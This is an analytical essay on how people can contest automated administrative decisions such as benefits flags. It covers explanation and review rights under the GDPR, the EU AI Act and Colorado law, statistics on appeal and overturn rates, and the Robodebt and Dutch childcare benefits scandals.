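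A claimant can argue that an agency's rule breaks the law, as Deanna Amato did over Robodebt's income averaging. Somebody with authority over the rule has to hear that argument, because a caseworker who can only reapply the rule gives the claimant human review but no effective way to contest the rule. Individual appeals are still the wrong place to change a lawful rule. A claimant who thinks benefits are too low should try to change the law, since an official who quietly raised her payment would be unfair to everyone else.

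Huq accepts that machines should not settle ethical questions, and wrote in 2020 that they would be unable to do so for the foreseeable future. The claim about ability is weaker now that language models can follow an argument about whether a rule is fair. But that ability does not give them the authority to change public policy.

### Reasons owed to the person

A benefits agency has power over people who usually cannot go to another provider. Many lawyers and philosophers think it therefore owes them reasons for its decisions and a chance to respond, even when the decisions are correct. Similarly, a court that convicted only guilty people would still seem to wrong them if it never told them why or let them speak.

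*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) finds that legal systems require reasons partly out of respect for the affected person, but more to restrain the decision-maker. Human officials worry about their reputation and about being overruled, so having to explain themselves encourages care. Software has no such worries, so an automatically generated explanation may inform the affected person without making the decision more careful.

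Officials can also end up signing reasons that are not their own. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the time per ruling was expected to fall from three hours to five minutes. A referee could well agree with a draft after five minutes, but the claimant would receive several pages of reasoning that perhaps nobody had worked through.

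Some people go further and conclude that a human should decide. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* connects this preference with dignity, because power over someone's fate implies a hierarchy, so automated decisions may suggest that machines rank above people. Huq replies that human decisions can be humiliating too. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and might find an impersonal system easier to bear. Officials also often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

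These examples weaken the claim that dignity always favours a human decider. They are less effective against the view that the law has a moral claim on people's obedience only if they can take part. Huq admits to having no complete answer to that view, but does not find it convincing. Better accuracy figures cannot resolve this disagreement because it is about what makes public power legitimate.

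### Whether people value being heard

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether people care about a hearing only because it might change the result. They gave students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the target was set, some only after learning that it was final, and others not at all. Those who spoke too late to change the target still rated the procedure as fairer than those who had no say. Those who spoke in time rated it fairest, so influence mattered as well.

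This is good evidence that people value being heard even when it cannot affect the outcome, though the students had little at stake. If claimants likewise feel better after a hearing that cannot change anything, the benefits agency cannot tell from a satisfaction survey whether its appeals office works.

The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have argued that people who feel an official treated them fairly are more likely to obey the law afterwards. Huq notes that Nagin and Telep challenged this evidence in 2017. Much of it is correlational, and people who already trust the authorities may be more likely both to obey them and to call them fair.

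Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people to judge hypothetical decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. People rated machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as fairest and fully automated decisions as least fair. Their beliefs about accuracy partly explained the difference, so some may have favoured human involvement because they expected better results. The study varied the official's role rather than the affected person's chance to speak, so it is stronger evidence about attitudes to human decisions than about the value of a hearing.

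### Complaints as evidence of systematic faults

Appeals can also protect people who never appeal. Suppose the system wrongly stops payments to 50 claimants a year because they left hospital partway through a payment period. A random audit of 1,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims would have about a 60% chance of missing all of them. Five appeals in the same month that mention hospital would give an analyst a reason to search for the rest.

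Huq considers individuals too erratic a safeguard and prefers regular audits, but allows that reviewing single cases may help diagnose wider problems. Appeals give a distorted picture of a system's faults, because people don't appeal against payments they should not have received, and a fault that mostly affects people too ill or frightened to complain may stay hidden. Audits and appeals therefore catch different faults, and an agency that relied on only one would miss some.

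In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to system-wide regulation. Diakopoulos points out that unions and public-interest groups can gather more information than one person and keep up pressure for longer. Whether individuals or groups bring the challenges, they reveal a fault only if someone at the agency compares them.

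### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq's main objection is that sympathy for one person can lead to a worse system for everybody. The law already tolerates some mistakes, since even proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions. Huq thinks the important question about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system judged her, rather than whether it got her case wrong. Human review may add more errors than it removes, and money spent on individual cases could instead pay for testing that helps everyone. Correcting cases one at a time may also make it easier to leave a bad system in place.

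Huq uses American federal sentencing as an example of human discretion doing harm. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and some studies found larger racial disparities. This is a useful warning about giving officials general freedom to depart from a rule, but it is weaker evidence against appeals, because the change applied to all sentencing, not just to defendants who could show a mistake.

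Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality, so "well-calibrated" covers more than the statistical calibration of confidence scores. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese endorses this approach and suggests that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that laws insist most strongly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in such fields. High stakes are a reason to use machines if they make fewer mistakes.

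Coglianese gives the example of eBay's automated tool for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are more likely to use eBay again than those who never had a dispute. That may partly be because frequent customers have more disputes. Unhappy eBay users can also shop elsewhere, unlike people claiming benefits. But the tool shows that people can contest something without a human hearing their case.

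Huq's argument works best against a general right to a human decision. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that human failings do not by themselves justify machine decisions, because judging people involves special moral and emotional considerations. Huq's argument is much weaker against a right to contest decisions. Huq wants courts to be able to enforce the right to a well-calibrated decision, but a claimant could hardly enforce that right unless she knew that a system had judged her and could dispute how it worked.

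### Cost, delay, gaming and unequal use

Every safeguard uses resources that could help someone else. The 492 appeals in the first example would take 1,476 hours at three hours each. The agency also has to decide whether to keep paying people during an appeal. Stopping payments can ruin people who turn out to be entitled to them, while continuing payments gives people with no case a reason to appeal.

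An agency might try to save money by offering faster payments to claimants who give up their right to appeal. Claimants who urgently need money for rent would find it hard to refuse. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues against such bargains, on the grounds that a calculation that vulnerable people will be better off does not justify inducing them to give up basic rights.

Explanations can also help people cheat. *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (2019) argues that people try to get the best result for themselves, which can make an algorithm less accurate and force its owners to police their behaviour. If the agency says that an end date clears a flag, a dishonest claimant can invent one. The risk is smaller when the agency can confirm the date with the employer. This risk justifies checking evidence, and sometimes withholding the details of a fraud test,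 but it does not justify hiding from people the facts used against them.

Unequal use of appeals is harder to solve. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to affect who appeals. Suppose the 490 mistaken flags fall equally on two groups, and 60% of one group but only 20% of the other appeal, with 80% of those appeals succeeding. About 127 people in the first group and 206 in the second would still be without their money. Appeals would help both groups but create a gap between them that the software did not. Abolishing appeals would close that gap, but 157 more people would go without their money. A better remedy would be to help the second group appeal and to apply each successful argument to everyone in the same position.

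### Binns on individual justice

Even a perfectly calibrated system might fail to treat someone as an individual. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) describes *individual justice* as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Part of the reason is that a model that treats similar people alike still generalises across everyone who has the same recorded features, as *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) explains.

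Two claimants can miss the same deadline and have identical records, even though one was looking after her dying father and nobody recorded it. If the agency added a box for carers, it would only be sorting people into smaller groups, and other claimants would still miss deadlines for reasons the form doesn't list.

Huq replies that people generalise too, and that designers can give a machine evidence about the individual. Both points are fair. A good caseworker relies on experience with similar claims, and current language models can read a letter about a dying father without a form field for it. Binns's argument is therefore more persuasive as a claim about who should have the authority to make exceptions than as a claim about what software can take into account.

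Huq also says that nobody has a right to mercy, because it is discretionary. But where the law lets an agency excuse a missed deadline, claimants can have a right to have their request for an exception properly considered, even though they have no right to have it granted. Binns recognises that such judgment conflicts with consistency, and that offering it to only some people creates a new injustice.

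### If the system never erred on facts

Suppose a future system had every relevant fact and never recorded one wrongly. The arguments would then differ in how much force they kept:

| Reason for a challenge | Supports a human decision? | Supports human review? | Supports a right to contest? | Survives perfect facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants know facts the system lacks | No | Only if people judge the new facts better | Yes | No |
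| The rule itself is in dispute | Only if nobody can settle the values in advance | Yes, by someone with authority over the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Public power requires justification | Only if machines should not hold such power | Yes, if a person must answer for the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Challenges reveal systematic faults | No | Only if reviewers report patterns | Yes | Only for faulty rules |
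| Each case deserves individual judgment | Where the decision is mostly discretionary | Yes | Yes, but a person should hear the challenge | Yes |

The right to contest has the broadest support because it does not depend on people being more accurate than machines. The right to human review needs a further reason, such as a disputed value or a request for an exception. A general right to a human decision has the least support because it applies even to routine claims where the only question is whether a payroll record is correct.

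If the system always got the facts right, appeals would change far fewer results, so the objection that they cost too much would be stronger. A claimant could still argue that the agency's rule was unlawful or that the agency should have excused her late form. The agency could reasonably let software handle appeals that depend on checking a document, as long as she could take those other arguments to a person with the power to accept them.

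## How an affected person challenges a decision, and how often it works

The claimant whose former employer closed its payroll record late has a good case, because one document would prove that she had only one job. To get her money back, she has to learn that software flagged her claim, obtain reasons, find the mistake, prove it and reach somebody who can restore the payment. Diakopoulos describes a similar sequence but notes that real disputes are rarely so orderly. Research on dozens of disputes found that organisations deny responsibility, play down the harm, restrict complaint channels, withhold information and delay.

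People can drop out at every step. Suppose caseworkers accept all 4,900 mistaken flags from the agency's original system. Half of the people affected realise that they can object, half of those work out what went wrong, and 40% of those send in evidence before the deadline. That leaves 490 appeals, or one for every ten mistakes. If four in five succeed, the agency corrects 392 decisions and 4,508 stand. Deciding every appeal correctly would fix only 98 more. If everyone who worked out what went wrong also appealed in time, the agency would correct 980 decisions at the existing success rate.

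### Learning that a system was involved

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. A claimant whose money doesn't arrive knows that something is wrong, but a job applicant whom software ranked too low gets the same email as every other rejected applicant and has no reason to suspect an error.

Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions when obtaining their data, and again if asked. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that most people discover such a decision by asking to see their data. But somebody who doesn't suspect that software was involved is unlikely to ask.

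Colorado will require notice when it is more useful, after a decision has gone against someone. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, the organisation has 30 days after such a decision to describe it and the system's role in plain language. The organisation must also announce in advance that it uses a system that materially influences important decisions, but a prominent public notice is enough, and many people will ignore it.

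The Colorado law covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A system that looks for wrongful claims could be either covered or excluded. If the agency called it a fraud tool, the claimant might get no notice, even though her case involves a late payroll record and nobody has accused her of lying.

### Getting reasons

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment found that she could not afford it. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes her attempts to find out why in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Despite the refusal, it also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

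An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already complied, so the woman had to go to court again. In February 2025 the EU court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

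The court also limited companies' ability to withhold an explanation by citing trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave the credit agency four weeks to comply. This decision came more than five and a half years after the first judgment in the woman's favour. Other people can now rely on the ruling, but few would have pursued a dispute over a phone contract for so long.

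The benefits claimant cannot use this right if a caseworker properly weighed her claim, because it covers only decisions that were fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person made using a high-risk system's output. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that this duty falls on the organisation that used the output, not on the provider.

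It is unclear whether claimants can already rely on Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, and that the EU postponed only certain duties and types of system. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were, so an agency could argue that no benefits system is legally high-risk before December 2027. A claimant could reply that the Act already lists benefits systems and that Parliament did not change the right to an explanation. The claimant's reading fits the purpose of that right better than the agency's does, but it fits the structure of the Act less well.

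A right to information is of little use if the answer is too general. Colorado's law lets people ask for the types, categories and sources of data that a system used. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the state's draft rules, shows why these details are not enough. A rejected job applicant who hears that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer says its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, the applicant can check the record or question how the employer applied the requirement.

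California's rules for larger businesses come closer to this. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that people there will be able to ask how a system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output.

### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose the benefits system adds 40 points to a claim if payroll records show two employers at once, and 15 if a form arrives late. It flags any claim that scores more than 50. The claimant's form was a week late, so her score was 55. The agency could explain the decision in three ways:

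| Kind of explanation | What the agency might write | What she could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How the output arose | "Two employers in March added 40 points and a late form added 15. We flag claims above 50." | The dates of her old job |
| What would have changed it (a counterfactual) | "With only one employer in March, you would have scored 15 and we would not have flagged your claim." | The same dates, which she now knows were decisive |
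| Why the rules allow the decision (a justification) | "The law lets us stop payments to people with undeclared earnings." | Whether she had any, and whether a flag can prove it |

The EU court suggested that a counterfactual could be sufficient in a credit case. A counterfactual is short, requires no knowledge of the software, and may let a company keep its formula secret. Researchers usually produce one by searching for the record most similar to the person's own that would have led to a different output. This requires a definition of "similar", and there is no obvious way to decide whether moving the end of a job by two weeks is a larger change than moving the arrival of a form by one week.

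The same decision can have several true counterfactuals. For example, if the claimant's form had arrived on time, she would have scored 40 and kept her payments. But she knows the form was late, so if the agency told her only this, she would probably give up. To be useful for an appeal, a counterfactual should cover the facts that might be wrong, even if a smaller change to another fact would also have changed the decision.

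Counterfactuals can also help people meet a system's requirements. For example, a bank might tell a rejected borrower that repaying €2,000 of debt would get the loan approved. Researchers call this *actionable recourse* because the advice covers only things the person can change. The claimant, by contrast, should not have to change anything. Ji criticises research on recourse for usually taking the system's target as given. Under Robodebt, for example, a counterfactual could have shown Deanna Amato how much less she would have owed if she had earned less that year, but not that averaging her income was unlawful.

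She would have needed the justification to discover that. Contestability likewise separates the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. A score of 55 explains why the claimant's file reached a caseworker, but no benefits law makes that score a reason to stop her payments. If the agency cannot name a rule and the facts that satisfy it, that failure is her strongest ground for appeal.

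### Finding grounds and evidence

Even with a good explanation, the claimant has to compare it with her own records and decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about what they would need to challenge a system that identifies illegal holiday rentals. The interviews showed that contesting a decision is cooperative work, and that people's ability to do it depended on their dealings with front-line officials and third parties. An agency that improves its letters but closes its helpline may therefore leave claimants worse off.

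In another online experiment, explanations and a way to appeal made people rate the information and the procedure as fairer, but the experiment did not show that human oversight had the same effect. A further study found that human involvement did improve perceived fairness, and that people also cared about who the decision-maker was, what kind of model was used and where the data came from. These studies are good evidence of what people want, but they measured perceptions, not whether people could find a mistake. The two can differ, since the students in the experiment on work targets valued a hearing that could not change anything.

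Proof is often harder to get than an explanation. The claimant needs a letter from her old employer stating the date she left, but the employer was slow to update its payroll and has little reason to hurry for a former employee. She may have two weeks to reply and no money for a lawyer.

The agency could get the same fact more easily, because it already exchanges data with employers and could confirm the employment end dates of hundreds of people with one request. It makes sense to ask claimants for facts that only they know, such as a stay in hospital. But if the agency makes them prove something it could look up, the results will mostly depend on how good they are at paperwork. The agency can also accept weaker evidence at first, such as a final payslip, and check with the employer afterwards.

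### Reaching someone who can change the decision

People have several legal rights to human review, each covering different decisions. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives a right to human intervention in automated decisions based on a contract or consent. If a benefits agency relies on a statute instead, that statute must contain the safeguards. Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives similar protection for any significant, solely automated decision, whatever its legal basis.

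The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who get work through apps such as Uber, is stronger. It applies to decisions that automated systems support as well as those they make. The company must provide a contact person who can explain the decision. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account, and the company must give written reasons for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

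| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Solely automated, based on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to state their view, and a way to contest the decision | Does not itself cover decisions authorised by statute |
| UK Article 22C | Solely automated and significant | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | No rights if a person was meaningfully involved |
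| AI Act Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system | An explanation | No right to a review |
| Platform Work Directive | Made or supported by automated systems | An explanation, and a written reply within two weeks of asking for a review | Covers only platform work |
| Colorado's law | Materially influenced by an automated system | Correction of wrong data, and human review | Review only where "commercially reasonable" |

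None of these laws guarantees an independent reviewer. The GDPR refers to human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that made the decision, and in Colorado the organisation also chooses the reviewer. A colleague of the first caseworker can easily correct a date, but is a poor judge of whether the agency's rule is lawful and may see the original flag before reading the new evidence. Claimants who want an independent decision have to use the ordinary benefit appeals system. In Britain, most claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can go to a tribunal. This extra stage corrects some mistakes quickly, but people with good cases may give up before reaching the tribunal.

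Colorado's definition of human review is otherwise strict. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. In the claimant's case, that evidence would be the employer's letter.

The weak point of the Colorado law is enforcement. People cannot sue under it, though they keep any rights they have under other laws. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and usually has to give an organisation 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time post. The law applies for only half of that year, but the funding is still very little for a state where millions of people apply for loans, jobs and homes.

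The detailed rules are also in dispute. The attorney general must adopt them before the law takes effect, and Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft set out what human review requires and what people must be told after a decision goes against them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations want stronger rules.

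### Obtaining a remedy

A successful appeal should restore the claimant's payments and give her the money she missed. It should also correct the payroll record, because otherwise the system will probably flag her again next month. Colorado's law gives people a way to correct factual errors in their data, but not predictions or scores. That limit is reasonable if the agency recalculates her score with the right dates, but correcting the data won't help her if the old score stays on file.

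A slow appeal can do as much harm as the mistaken decision. If an appeal takes four months, the claimant may lose her home before she wins. *Contestability* therefore proposes protecting people from avoidable harm during a review. An agency could keep paying claimants who produce some evidence within two weeks, which would cost less than paying everyone who appeals.

People who also need compensation can claim it under the GDPR, though they may have to go to court. Under the Platform Work Directive, a company whose decision infringed a worker's rights must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. The company must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

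### Appeal rates and overturn rates

Good figures on appeals against automated decisions are scarce because organisations seldom record which decisions involved software. The best available figures cover large systems that use software in some decisions.

Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide health cover for older and disabled Americans, who often need the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that insurers wholly or partly refused about 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Roughly 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while nobody challenged about 3.6 million refusals.

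EU law lets social media users take content moderation disputes to certified outside bodies, though the platforms do not have to accept the result. According to the European Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

It is tempting to conclude that insurers are wrong four times out of five and platforms about half the time. But people choose which decisions to appeal, so an overturn rate does not measure how often the original decisions were wrong. Two imaginary agencies could have the same overturn rate with very different error rates, even if their appeals offices never make a mistake:

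| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Payments wrongly stopped | 500 | 5,000 |
| Appeals by people with a good case | 400 | 400 |
| Appeals by people without one | 100 | 100 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Mistakes that remain | 100 | 4,600 |

The Medicare figures put only very wide limits on how often insurers' refusals were wrong. Assuming every appeal reached the right result, the rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unchallenged refusal was correct, to about 98%, if every one was a mistake. The true rate is presumably well inside that range, since doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win, but the appeal figures alone are not enough to determine it.

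An overturned decision may have been reasonable when the organisation made it. For example, a doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it on appeal. An organisation may also give in because fighting a small claim costs more than paying it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies that hear social media disputes, decides in the user's favour by default if a platform does not supply the content, and counts those cases as overturned. An upheld decision can still be wrong if the reviewer applied the same bad rule.

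A high overturn rate combined with few appeals suggests that many similar mistakes may remain among the decisions that nobody appealed. An organisation should respond by checking a random sample of those decisions. It should not try to lower the overturn rate, because the easiest way to do that is to reject more appeals.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents' appeals over childcare benefits failed for years because the courts accepted an all-or-nothing repayment rule. The government pays part of many families' childcare costs in advance, and parents must later show that they paid their own share. If parents could not prove a small part of it, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros over a missing document or a minor error.

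Software helped the authority choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that, from 2013, scored applications for risk and used nationality as a factor, so that people without Dutch nationality received higher scores. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but had no information about why a score was high, and so could not explain it to the parents.

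Other families came under suspicion without the model. In 2014 officials stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised this treatment in 2017 and recommended compensation, but many parents waited years for it. Some who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

A parent who got past these obstacles still had to win in court. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required the authority to reclaim the full amount. A parent could therefore prove that they had spent nearly all the money on childcare and still lose. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to this strict reading for too long.

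In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. Journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer who represented many parents from the same childminding agency did much to expose the scandal. The lawyer could see that her clients had received the same treatment, which none of them could have learned from their own file.

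The harm in the scandal came mainly from the all-or-nothing rule and from officials who treated parents as fraudsters, though some accounts focus on the algorithm. A perfectly fair model would only have spread the investigations more evenly. Better explanations of the risk score would likewise have helped these families less than a court willing to question the rule.

### Correcting the cases that nobody appeals

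Suppose that late payroll records cause 600 of the benefits agency's 4,900 mistaken flags. If one in ten of those claimants appeals and four in five succeed, individual appeals correct 48 cases. Someone has to notice what the cases have in common before the other 552 can be corrected.

A collective complaint can reveal a pattern across decisions, because a union or advice centre sees many letters, and it can also challenge the rule itself. The Platform Work Directive lets representatives request reviews on workers' behalf where national law allows it, and the Uber fine began with a collective complaint. But a group has to find its members first, and the Uber case took about six years. People who belong to no organisation, or who are ashamed of owing money, are the least likely to join.

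An audit does not depend on anyone complaining. In a random sample of 1,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims, about six would involve a late payroll record. The sample would also contain about 43 mistaken flags with other causes, so an analyst would have to record the cause of each mistake to see the pattern. The agency could use the audit to estimate how many people the fault affects, but the audit alone would correct only the cases in the sample.

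Once the agency knows the cause, it can correct similar cases automatically. It could search for every stopped payment where two jobs overlapped by less than a month and ask the employers for the true end dates. If the search found 90% of the affected claimants, 540 people would get their money back, including those who never understood the letter. The search might also find 200 people who really had two jobs. The agency could restore everyone's payments at once and check afterwards, or wait for the employers' replies and leave the 540 without income for longer.

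Automatic correction is much safer when it favours the claimant, because an agency that restores a payment by mistake loses a limited sum. If the agency used the same method to reclaim past payments, any fault in the search would create false debts on a large scale, which is essentially what Robodebt did. A person should therefore examine the evidence in each case before the agency takes money back.

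Correcting everyone in the same position can also be slow if the agency calculates each person's exact loss first. From late 2020 the Dutch government offered affected parents a flat payment of €30,000, with a full assessment later for those who had lost more. This gave some families more than they had lost, but it got money to people who had already waited years. The benefits agency could similarly restore payments at the last undisputed rate and settle the difference afterwards.
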